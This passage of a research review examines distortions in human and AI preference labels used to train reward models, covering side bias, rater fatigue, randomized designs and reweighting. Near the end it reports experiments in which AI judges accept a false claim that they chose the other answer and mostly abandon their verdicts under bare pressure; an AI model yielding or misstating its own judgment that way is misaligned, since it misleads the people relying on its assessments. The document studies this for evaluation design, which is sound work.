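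*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that most versions of the model treat a rater's severity as the same for everything they grade, though some let it shift. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that the Rasch tradition treats a poor model fit as a warning about the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than a reason to keep adding terms to the model.

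Severity cancels out of a preference label, so useful terms must involve something that differs between the two answers. For a suspected bias about length, a developer could write:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = r_A - r_B + b_i\,s + (\theta_i + \kappa t)\,d$$

The first added term is for side bias, where *b* is rater *i*'s bias and *s* is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second is for length, where *d* is 1 if only A is long, −1 if only B is long and 0 otherwise. θ is the rater's usual leaning toward long answers, and κ is the change in that leaning with each hour *t* of work.

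*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends including terms for side and rater when modeling AI judges' choices, and *OSCAR* (2026) shows that leaving out the side term makes such judges look less sensitive to quality than they are. The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose one answer is better by 1 on the log-odds scale and appears equally often on each side, and the rater's preference for one side is also 1. The rater picks the better answer 88% of the time when it is on the favored side and 50% when it is on the other, or 69% overall. A model without a side term estimates the margin between the answers as 0.8 instead of 1.

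### Two explanations that fit equally well

Extra terms can't help if the data never separate the causes. Suppose rested raters compare pairs of short answers in the morning, and tired raters compare long answers with short ones in the evening. Each pair gets one label. Long answers win 40% of the evening comparisons, a margin of −0.41. Either long answers are worse, or tired raters dislike them:

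| Explanation | Short against short, rested | Long against short, tired | Long against short, rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers are worse by 0.41 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Tired raters take 0.41 off long answers | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The explanations differ only in the last column, and nobody collected those labels. Any mixture of the two explanations fits the collected labels equally well. With a million more evening labels, we could estimate the 0.41 more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how much of it comes from tiredness. An ordinary reward model will learn the first explanation because its only input is the text.

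Four kinds of records would help separate the explanations:

- Timestamps show how long each rater had been working.
- Rater identities let the developer compare the same person early and late, in case the evening raters simply have different tastes.
- Display order shows whether long answers appeared more often on a side that raters disfavor.
- Repeated items can supply the missing column, if rested and tired raters judge the same long and short answers.

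The first three records are useful only if conditions overlapped, for example because some raters saw long answers while rested. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, using the Anthropic dataset's separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. When each goal appeared in training only with its own kind of prompt, all three reward model designs scored below 55% on the reverse pairings of goal and prompt, where guessing would give 50%, even though the models were told which goal each label reflected. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the reverse pairings, though the labels for these were synthetic.

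### A leaning that every rater shares

Even with complete overlap, the labels can show that Ana likes long answers more than Ben does, but not whether Ben's own liking is a bias or a sound judgment that longer answers are better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that adding the same amount to every rater's leaning toward a feature, and subtracting it from that feature's reward, changes no predicted label.

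This correction method requires the developer to name the suspect feature and decide how common it should be. By default, the trained model keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. Ordinary direct preference optimization on labels from MultiPref's 227 raters made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average. The correction removed about half of that increase, and about half of the increase in a larger model. Some of the added length may have been useful, so the result doesn't show that half of it was distortion.

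Ferrara and colleagues tested the correction on 60 simulated raters with a known bias toward answers signed with particular groups of names. It removed 81% to 95% of the resulting shift in the models' signatures. The test was favorable because the labels were generated with the same formula that the method assumes. Using a single bias term for all raters worked about as well as using one for each rater. A language model has no information about who will rate its answer, so training can only shift it toward the raters' average bias.

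### Reweighting the raters

If the developer knows whom the labels should represent, reweighting can correct the mix of raters. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the labels. In the earlier example, group X supplied 80% of the labels but made up half of the population, so its weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and group Y's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights, answer A's share falls from 56% back to 50%. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, since 100 labels with these weights carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

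In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adjust for an unrepresentative rater pool by copying labels from underrepresented groups. If a tweet has six labels from one group and three from another, and the groups are equally large in the population, they copy each of the three labels once so that both groups have six. They tested this on the tweets from Kern and colleagues' layout experiment, using two simulated types of rater, one stricter than the other. For offensive language, the model's predicted probabilities became about as accurate as with a representative pool, but its yes-or-no classifications hardly changed. The method brought no clear gain for hate speech labels, which were rarer.

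Reweighting assumes that the raters in each group resemble the people they represent. Maurer and colleagues' results suggest that matching on age or gender alone may achieve little. Reweighting also can't undo a rating condition that affected every rater. If all the raters were in a hurry, the reweighted labels will still reflect hurried judgments.

### When there was no preference to recover

Some researchers respond to noisy labels by modeling the noise in more detail. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes one model in which a rater is sometimes fully committed and sometimes labels at random, and another that assigns each rater a reliability number. The case for such models is that unstable answers can still be informative. A person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training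 on that preference can be reasonable.

One objection is that noise models don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Suppose raters split evenly over two replies to "Hello", and over whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion. Both pairs get a margin of 0. The first split may mean nobody cares, in which case the developer can drop the pair. The second may come from two groups with firm and opposite views, and dropping it would hide a disagreement that matters to users. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases.

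When raters have no preference, their answers distort the results more if they follow the question's wording or the display order, because a noise model without terms for those influences will represent the pattern as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers where the rater had no opinion, and revising the question or screen where the task itself produced the answer.

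## Can randomized labeling remove the distortion?

If tired raters see only one kind of pair, no statistical correction can separate the effect of tiredness from a real preference. A developer can avoid this problem by randomizing, before collecting any labels, who judges which pair, when they judge it, and on which side of the screen each answer appears. Raters will still get tired, so part of the distortion will remain in the labels.

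### Hard prompts at the end of a shift

Suppose half of a project's prompts are hard, and the labeling software always puts them in the second half of a shift. By then, raters choose the shorter of two answers 10 percentage points more often than they did at the start. Suppose also that fresh raters split evenly between the shorter and longer answers. The share of labels favoring the shorter answer then depends on the order:

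| Order | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts always late | 50% | 60% |
| Random order | 55% | 55% |

With the fixed order, hard prompts always come late in a shift, so the labels can't show whether raters favor short answers because the prompts are hard or because it is late in the shift. The reward model learns to favor short answers on hard prompts by a margin of 0.41. With random order, half of the labels on each kind of prompt come from late in a shift, and the model learns to favor short answers by 0.20 on every prompt.

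With random order, how late an item is rated no longer depends on its content. The developer can now trust the comparison between easy and hard prompts, which correctly shows no difference. But the average share is 55% under both orders, 5 percentage points higher than fresh raters would give.

Random order spreads the bias over all prompts, which can make the finished language model worse. The earlier formula for ideal training gives an example, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a model that starts out writing the short answer half the time. The fixed order leads to short answers on 98% of hard prompts and 50% of easy ones, or 74% overall. Random order leads to short answers on 88% of both.

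Random order mainly helps the developer measure the shift. Early and late raters judge the same kinds of pairs, so if one group chooses the short answer 50% of the time and the other 60%, the difference must come from lateness or chance. The estimate is more precise if raters judge the same pairs early and late, because differences between pairs then can't affect the comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that a link between distressing work and changes in raters' preferences shows cause and effect only if the study separates exposure from changes in the mix of tasks.

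The developer must still decide which rating condition to treat as the standard. Later in their work, raters may be tired, or they may have learned that the longer answers are mostly padding. A developer who trusts fresh raters can subtract the effect of lateness from every label, while one who trusts practiced raters can adjust the early labels instead. Developers can also match the conditions in which people use the chatbot, which may include reading its answers at the end of a long day.

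### Why side bias is easier to remove

Randomizing which side each answer appears on can cancel side bias, because swapping the answers reverses its effect. It can't cancel the effect of lateness, which favors the shorter answer on either side.

In the earlier example, one answer leads by a margin of 1 and raters' preference for one side is also worth 1. The reward model would learn a margin of 2 if the better answer were always on the favored side, and a margin of 0 if it were always on the other. Randomizing the sides lowers the better answer's share only from 73% to 69%, and two equally good answers get exactly 50% each. The bias then slightly shrinks every margin without favoring either answer.

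A stronger side bias shrinks the margin more. With the side term of 1.8 from the code-completion votes in Copilot Arena, randomizing sides would reduce a margin of 1 to about 0.5.

Fitting a term for the side on which each answer appeared recovers the rest, if the developer recorded which answer was on the left. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that reward models usually omit this term, on the assumption that an answer's side doesn't affect how much a rater values it.

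### Five designs

Developers can randomize several parts of the labeling process, and each answers a different question:

| What chance decides | What the developer can learn | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which rater judges which item | How groups of raters differ on comparable items | Specialists spend time on items that don't need them |
| The order in which a rater works under two conditions | The effect of a condition on the same people | The first condition may affect the second |
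| Which raters share which items | How much labels vary by item, rater and occasion | Fewer distinct items for the same money |
| Which version of the question or screen a rater gets | The effect of the version | Many raters per version |
| Which rater handles an item, used as an "instrument" | The effect of something the developer can't assign, such as haste | An imprecise estimate and a strong assumption |

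When people score answers to their own prompts, their tastes are correlated with their topics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn that niche questions should be answered with jargon, whoever asks them. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this correlation.

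Even with random assignment, one system's outputs may go to an unusually lenient rater by chance. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much this matters, using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages by professional translators. They repeatedly drew small simulated studies from these ratings and checked whether a second study would rank the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rankings were much more stable when one rater judged every system's version of the same document than when the translations were assigned separately. For English to German, stability roughly doubled.

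A preference comparison already has this advantage within each pair, because the rater sees both answers. A developer ranking several models could extend it by giving one rater all the pairs for a prompt, but that rater would read some answers repeatedly and might remember earlier choices.

To test the effect of a time limit, a developer could have each rater work both with and without it, and counterbalance the order so that half start with the limit and half start without it. This prevents practice from making one condition look better, but *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) warns that it works only if any carryover from the first condition to the second is symmetric and cancels out. Researchers often can't check this in advance.

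Suppose hurried raters choose the short answer 60% of the time and unhurried raters 50%. If all raters choose it 4 points more often in their second block, whichever condition came first, the averages are 62% and 52%, and the difference is still 10 points. If instead only the raters who started with the time limit shift by 4 points, because they keep rushing in their second block, the averages are 60% and 52%, and the effect appears to be 8 points. Comparing only the first blocks would give the correct 10 points, but it would ignore half of the labels and compare different people.

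In their crossed design, Riley and colleagues rotated seven raters through seven sets of documents. Raters A, B and C judged the first set, B, C and D the second, and so on. A and B share two sets but A and D share none, so the developer can compare A with D only through other raters. If A, B and D judged the first set instead, B, C and E the second, and so on, every two raters would share exactly one set, with the same number of ratings.

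When the number of ratings is fixed, having raters share documents can make rankings less stable. Riley and colleagues found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They caution that the result may not hold for less expert raters or other tasks. A stable ranking can also be wrong if the raters share a bias.

Developers can randomly assign raters to different screens or questions, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their driving game. In most of their experiments, every group judged the same pairs of paths. When the researchers excluded someone for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, they recruited a replacement to judge the same pairs.

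Replacing people who fail the attention check keeps the pairs comparable, but the raters may still differ between versions. If a demanding version causes more people to fail, those who remain will be unusually attentive. This is a real possibility here, because people trained to judge the driver's decisions in one game and then tested in another reported more trouble focusing than those trained to count points. Developers should report how many people they replaced in each version.

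They should also assign versions within each office instead of giving whole offices different versions. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a noisy office or a strict manager for an effect of the screen.

Some conditions can't be assigned directly. A developer who wants to know how haste affects choices can't just compare quick labels with slow ones, because easy pairs take less time. An alternative is to use an instrumental variable, which changes the condition of interest at random and affects the label in no other way. If the software assigns pairs to raters at random, being sent to a habitually quick rater could serve as the instrument.

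Suppose one group of raters hurries through 60% of its pairs and another through 20%. The first group picks the short answer in 54% of its labels and the second in 50%. The groups differ by 4 points in their choices and 40 points in how often they hurry, so hurrying appears to raise the chance of picking the short answer by 4/0.4 = 10 points. With 1,000 labels per group, this estimate has a standard error of almost 6 points.

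The bigger problem is that quick raters may differ in other ways. If they favor short answers by an extra 2 points even when unhurried, the estimate rises to 15. A randomly assigned minimum viewing time would be a better instrument, because it changes how long raters look at a pair and is unrelated to their other traits.

A second rater's score can also serve as an instrument when the developer uses scores to predict something else, such as whether users come back. If half of the variation in one rater's scores is noise, the estimated effect will be half its true size. Dividing the covariance between the second score and the outcome by the covariance between the two scores recovers the full effect if the raters' errors are independent of each other. Random assignment makes independence more plausible but doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, in *Experimenting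 with Measurement Error Techniques with Applications to the Caltech Cohort Study*, replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for such measurement error.

### A plan for 1,000 pairs

A developer with 1,000 pairs and 20 raters could combine several of these designs. Each rater judges 40 pairs in the first hour of a shift and 40 in the last, with other work in between. The pairs fall at random into two groups:

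- 800 pairs get one label each, from a random rater, in a random hour and with the answers on random sides.
- 200 pairs get four labels each, from four different raters. Two judge the pair in the first hour and two in the last. In each hour, one rater sees answer A on the left and the other sees it on the right.

A week later, each rater judges ten of the first-hour pairs again, in the first hour of a shift and with the answers on the same sides as before. The total is 800 + 800 + 200 = 1,800 labels, which cost $900 at the 50 cents per label in the earlier example from Ghafouri and colleagues. One label per pair would cost $500, and three labels per pair, a common choice, would cost $1,500.

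The plan makes four comparisons possible:

| Comparison | What it measures | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Left against right | Side bias | 2.5 points in the share choosing the left |
| First hour against last | Any lean toward short answers that develops during the shift | 5 points |
| One rater, a week apart | How often raters change their minds | 5.5 points, if 80% of labels match |
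| Different raters, same pair | Disagreement between people | Depends on how much the pairs vary |

If raters match their own earlier labels 80% of the time but match other raters only 65% of the time, most of the 15-point gap reflects lasting differences between people.

The plan would probably reveal the 10-point lean in the opening example. It could easily miss a 3-point lean, since an 80% chance of detecting one would take about 8,700 labels. The 5-point margin assumes that all raters change by the same amount during the shift. If the change varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin grows to about 7 points.

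Twenty raters are too few to compare two versions of the screen. If people's rates of choosing the shorter answer have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, ten raters per version would leave a margin of error of about 14 points. Spreading the 1,800 labels over 180 raters would reduce the margin to about 6 points, but each person would then judge only ten pairs, too few to show what happens during a shift. A developer who wants to study both the screen and the shift needs two separate experiments or a much larger one.

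Ghafouri and colleagues recommend two further features that this plan lacks. They suggest including equivalent items in different words, to find preferences that depend on phrasing, and several items for each concept, to find raters who interpret a word such as "helpful" differently.

### Training on randomly assigned texts

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, build random assignment into the training method, using ratings of single texts rather than preference labels. On social media, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on such ratings may learn that hateful posts please readers. Lin and colleagues want to know how the whole population would respond to each text, including people who would never have chosen to read it.

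If chance decides who reads what, the people who read a text are, on average, like everyone else. Their ratings can then predict how people would respond to a language model that writes some texts more often than the experiment displayed them. The method, called causal preference optimization, estimates the average rating such a model would receive:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{shown}}(x_i)}\,y_i$$

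Here $y_i$ is the rating of text $x_i$, and the fraction is the model's chance of writing the text divided by the experiment's chance of displaying it. Suppose an experiment displays two texts equally often, and they get average ratings of 80 and 40. If a model writes the first text 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, the texts get weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and the model's estimated rating is (1.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40)/2 = 70. Training changes the model to raise this estimate.

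Large weights make the estimate unreliable because a few ratings can dominate it. A second version of the method therefore adds a program that predicts ratings and can learn from a larger, non-random dataset. If the program predicts 70 and 50 for the two texts, the initial estimate is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65. The randomized ratings were 10 points higher than predicted for the first text and 10 lower for the second. Weighting these errors as before adds 5 points, which gives the correct 70. This version is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the display probabilities or the predictions are right.

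Lin and colleagues tested both versions with Llama 2 7B, a small language model. One dataset contained online comments that raters had marked as hateful or not. The other contained short texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong, with readers' responses on how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 judged which of two models had written the better text for the purpose. The doubly robust version beat training on predicted ratings alone on the hate speech data, and the simpler version did so on the Hong Kong data.

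The researchers also reversed every Hong Kong rating used to train the prediction program, so that the most persuasive texts appeared the least persuasive. Training on predictions alone then became significantly worse, but the doubly robust version, which still had the correct randomized ratings, did not. This is good evidence that a randomized sample can protect against bad predictions, although reversing every rating is a much cruder distortion than haste or tiredness would cause.

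The test also relied on a noisy judge, GPT-4. On 200 pairs of Hong Kong texts, its chance-corrected agreement with individual people was only 0.22, though people agreed with one another even less (0.17). The theory uses the experiment's known display probabilities, but Lin and colleagues replaced them with estimates from a language model because these worked better in practice. The mathematical guarantee then holds only if either those estimates or the rating predictions are right.

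The method randomizes only who reads which text. If every reader were in a hurry, the method would correctly find the texts that hurried readers like. Lin and colleagues leave extending the method to preference labels for future work.

### When assignment is not fully random

The same weights can help when the chances are unequal but known. Suppose scheduling puts 80% of hard pairs late in the shift and 20% early. With the shares from the opening example, the short answer wins 58% of these labels. Weighting each late label by 1/0.8 and each early label by 1/0.2 brings the share to 55%, as in a random order, but makes the estimate less precise, by as much as in the earlier example of reweighting groups.

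Active learning, as Liu and colleagues describe it, chooses both the comparisons and the raters that are most informative for training the reward model. The algorithm may send the hardest pairs to the best raters, which confounds the difficulty of a pair with the rater who labels it. The developer can correct for this by recording the probability of each assignment and using it to weight the labels, as long as no probability is zero. If ordinary raters never see hard pairs, weighting cannot recover what they would have chosen.

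Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that every combination of interest have some chance of occurring, a condition they call positivity. Their other main requirement, unconfoundedness, is that no hidden trait of the raters affects both which texts they judge and which answers they prefer. Their experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness labels tested what happens as assignment becomes less random.

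They varied the share of prompts that matched the rater's goal, such as requests for help judged for helpfulness. At 50%, the goal and the type of prompt were unrelated, as they would be under random assignment. At 100%, they always went together. The researchers compared three reward models, all of which received the rater's goal as an input:

- The base model read the goal along with the text.
- The "multihead" model condensed the text into one summary, a list of numbers, and scored it separately for each goal.
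- The "adversarial" model also trained a second network to guess the goal from the summary, and adjusted the summary so that the guess would fail. This discouraged it from relying on the type of prompt.

When some mismatched prompts were present, the multihead model was significantly more accurate on them than the base model, and the adversarial model did better still, especially when mismatches were rare. When 100% of prompts were matched, all three models failed. A better model can therefore make good use of a small share of randomized data, but it can't make up for having none. The models were also given each rater's goal, which developers seldom know.

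### Randomizing the answers themselves

Assigning raters at random doesn't separate qualities that go together in the answers. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created labels from a formula that gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions and one quarter to truthfulness. They trained reward models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on new pairs:

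| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested the model only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so this is a realistic concern. A formula produced all the labels, so no rater's mood or schedule affected them.

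The solution is to vary the answers' features independently. Political scientists do this in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two candidates or policies with randomly combined features. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto developed the statistical theory in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* because ordinary survey experiments can't show which part of a complex description affects people's choices. A chatbot developer could generate answers that are randomly short or long, warm or plain, and with or without a list. The Hong Kong texts were built in a similar way, from randomly chosen themes such as bravery or mistreatment.

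Randomizing features doesn't make people answer consistently. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. They also show that this noise biases the results. If 11% of choices flip at random, a real 10-point effect of warmth will appear as a little under 8 points. King (2025), in a lecture on the same work, said the correction requires one extra survey question, which helps researchers estimate how reliably people answer. In preference labeling, the repeated pairs in the 1,000-pair plan could serve the same purpose.

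### When one item affects the next

All of these designs become harder to interpret if judging one item changes the next judgment. The standard theory assumes "no interference", meaning that a rater's response to an item depends only on that item. Lin and colleagues assume a version in which nobody's rating depends on the texts that other people received. Raters who discuss their work, as the students labeling Setswana tweets may have done, would violate that version. Order effects violate the standard assumption within a single rater's session.

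Suppose raters choose the shorter answer in a pair 60% of the time when they have just read a very long answer, and 50% of the time otherwise. Two developers each put the same pair in a randomly ordered batch. In the first batch, 20% of the pairs contain a very long answer, and raters choose the shorter answer 52% of the time. In the second, 80% do, and raters choose it 58% of the time. Both developers randomized correctly, but they got different results for the same pair because the rest of the batch differed.

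Within one batch, random order still makes the comparison between items fair on average, because every item is equally likely to follow a long one. It also lets the developer measure the interference by comparing labels given after long answers with labels given after short ones. But to remove the interference, the developer needs a standard to correct the labels against. Chatbot users rarely judge dozens of unrelated pairs in a row, so the best standard may be a judgment made on its own.

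One way to collect such judgments is to give each person a single task. In the human study for *RLHS* (2025), which tested a new way of training AI shopping assistants, the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and gave each person only one shopping scenario. They also prevented anyone from taking part twice, because a bad experience could change how a person saw chatbots. This approach would be expensive for ordinary preference labeling, since every new rater must first learn the instructions.

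### Trials with real raters

Few published studies have used these designs to test how rating conditions affect preferences between chatbot answers. The driving-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest in design, but they didn't involve chatbot answers and most of their groups were tiny. *RLHS* used random assignment to compare ways of training AI assistants, not ways of collecting labels.

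Wu ran experiments with chatbot answers, as did Shi and colleagues, but Wu made the swaps after raters had chosen, and the display test covered only ten pairs.

A lack of labels does not explain why trials are scarce. Raters supplied over 120,000 labels for HelpSteer3-Preference. Detecting a 3-point change between the start and end of a work shift takes 8,700, so the dataset could have supported such a trial if the vendor had assigned pairs to hours at random and recorded the time of each label.

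## Would AI raters avoid the problem?

Developers can replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models that read a prompt and two outputs and pick the better one. An AI judge doesn't get tired or distressed, and it doesn't work shifts. But someone still has to choose the model, write the question and arrange the outputs, and those choices can change the labels too.

### Same model, different version of the task

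In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets that people had labeled in the five-layout experiment. They kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language fixed and created 12 versions of the task by varying three things:

- whether the model answered both questions in one request, in either order, or in separate requests
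- whether it received one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence

Each model labeled every tweet three times under each version. The median agreement (kappa) between a model's labels was 0.91 across runs of the same version and 0.76 across different versions. Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers compared versions using each model's most common label from its three runs.

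Repeating one version can't reveal this problem, because repetition measures random label noise and the effect of the version is a directional bias. If a model marks fewer tweets as offensive when it receives six at once, it will do so in every run, and the runs will agree. For the share of tweets marked offensive, the margin of error from sampling alone was 1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs raised it only to 1.6, while adding the variation between versions raised it to 11.1. The choice of model also mattered, with GPT-5.4 marking an average of 19% of the tweets as hateful and GPT-4o-mini marking 40%.

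### Are models more sensitive than people?

Across the 12 versions, the share of tweets that a model marked had a standard deviation of 5.6 points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech. Across the five human layouts, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7. The two sets of changes differed, because no human layout asked for confidence or put six tweets in one question. When Reiter and colleagues used only the six versions without a confidence question, the models' standard deviations fell to 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures.

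One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounts for much of the remaining gap. Receiving six tweets at once lowered the share it marked as offensive by 20 points, but changed the other six models' shares by less than 6 points. Adding up the separate effects that the paper reports for those six models gives standard deviations of roughly 3 points for offensive language and 4 for hate speech, so they were about as sensitive as people on offensive language. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive than people on both questions, at roughly 1 and 2 points.

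The human experiment predicted the models' reactions poorly. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that the models marked as offensive by 2.7 points. Part of this difference comes from question order, because people saw hate speech listed first, while the models were asked about offensive language first. When the models were asked about hate speech first, the share they marked as offensive still rose, by 1.1 points.

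These results concern labels for single tweets. An AI judge's overall strictness, like a human rater's, mostly cancels out when it compares two answers, so side bias can distort preference labels more directly.

### Side bias in AI judges

The largest recent test is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. For 17 of the judges, they measured how often the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The average was 9.9% on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot answers, and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Judges differed widely:

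| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench | Agreement between identical runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.99 |

Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself most often but was among the judges most affected by swapping. A developer who tested the judges only by having them repeat their judgments would have rated it the most reliable.

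Norman and colleagues also report a side bias for each judge, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. It ranges from 0.002 to 0.192. Without ties, side bias can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change when the positions are swapped, but for several judges it does, so the swap results are easier to interpret. They also turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the judges might behave differently in normal use.

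Older AI judges were less consistent. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 and found that the same answer won in both orders in only 57% to 82% of MT-Bench comparisons. The two studies used different pairs and response options, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Koo and colleagues' figure implies that swapping the order reversed 20% to 40% of people's preferences, again on different pairs.

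Side bias is usually worst when the answers are close in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of the same news article that were similar in length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. The judges usually favored the position next to the article. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, and the second in both orders on about 26% when the article came after them.

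A judge's side bias can also differ between tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. Norman and colleagues found only a slight side bias for the same model on MT-Bench. Ai and colleagues tested eight judges on chatbot answers with advertisements, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear order effect. On MT-Bench, however, its verdicts were more sensitive to order than average. A developer therefore needs to measure side bias on the task the judge will be used for.

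### How far swapping the answers helps

A developer can have the judge compare every pair in both orders and average the results. This cancels side bias, but it can also hide a real preference. Suppose one answer is better by a margin of 1, and the judge's side bias adds 2 to whichever answer is on the favored side. If the developer has turned off the randomness in the judge's answers, as many do, the judge will always choose the favored side, and the two orders will produce a tie. With randomness on, a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry formula will choose the better answer 95% of the time when that answer is on the favored side and 27% of the time when it is on the other. The average is 61%, which correctly identifies the better answer.

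*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) showed this with three small models that chose paint colors for a child's room. With randomness off, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in each of 12 tests, but with it on, repeated choices revealed a significant preference for one color in eight of those tests. The researchers had selected pairs in which neither color consistently won, so averaging would hide less in ordinary data. The models also favored the first position when both colors were good and the second when both were poor. A correction with a single position-bias term per judge would miss that pattern.

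Another option is to let the judge call two answers equal. When Zarei and colleagues tested this alone with an ordinary question about overall quality, it increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order but not in the other. Allowing ties and also having judges reflect in writing on four separate qualities, such as coherence, reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same qualities without ties or written reflection. However, judging the qualities separately had itself usually increased disagreement. Compared with a forced choice on overall quality, the combination reduced disagreement in seven settings and increased it in one. It also produced a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, leaving few clear preferences to train on.

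Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a bias toward a feature of the answers themselves, such as length. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues equalized the summaries' lengths and 57% afterward. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since longer summaries can include more facts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, so the effect may depend on the task or on how researchers measure it.

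An AI judge that gives the same verdict whichever output it sees first can still disagree with people. *DIAL* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the order effects of several AI judges and then calibrating the judges to a limited number of human comparisons.

### Judges told that they chose the other answer

Wu also adapted the swapped-choice experiment for 15 AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the judge had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. Human raters had let 91% of the swaps pass.

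The judges had an advantage over people, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give their choice without reasons, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other judges also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still almost never did.

Open pressure was far more effective. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the judge had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Wu gave no argument for the other answer, so the judges had little reason to switch, but the median judge did so 91.4% of the time. This figure excludes two of the 15 judges because a coding error had mixed their results from the two conditions.

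Wu again intervened only after the first choice, so the results matter mainly when several judges discuss a pair or when a prompt reveals someone else's opinion. A developer can avoid much of this risk by asking once and leaving other people's opinions out of the prompt.

### Distortions learned from people

An AI judge trained on human labels may learn the distortions in them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated this with an image-recognition network, not a language model. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

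Noise in the labels caused the increase. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point shift toward "sad", its answers shifted by 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If nothing in the image predicts the label, always guessing the more common one gives the most correct answers.

People were most biased early in the session, answering "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 51.9% afterward. They apparently corrected themselves with practice, but the network was trained on the early labels too, so a temporary bias among raters can become a lasting one in the model. The model's bias can also spread back to people. A new group answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing the network's answers and 56.3% while working with it.

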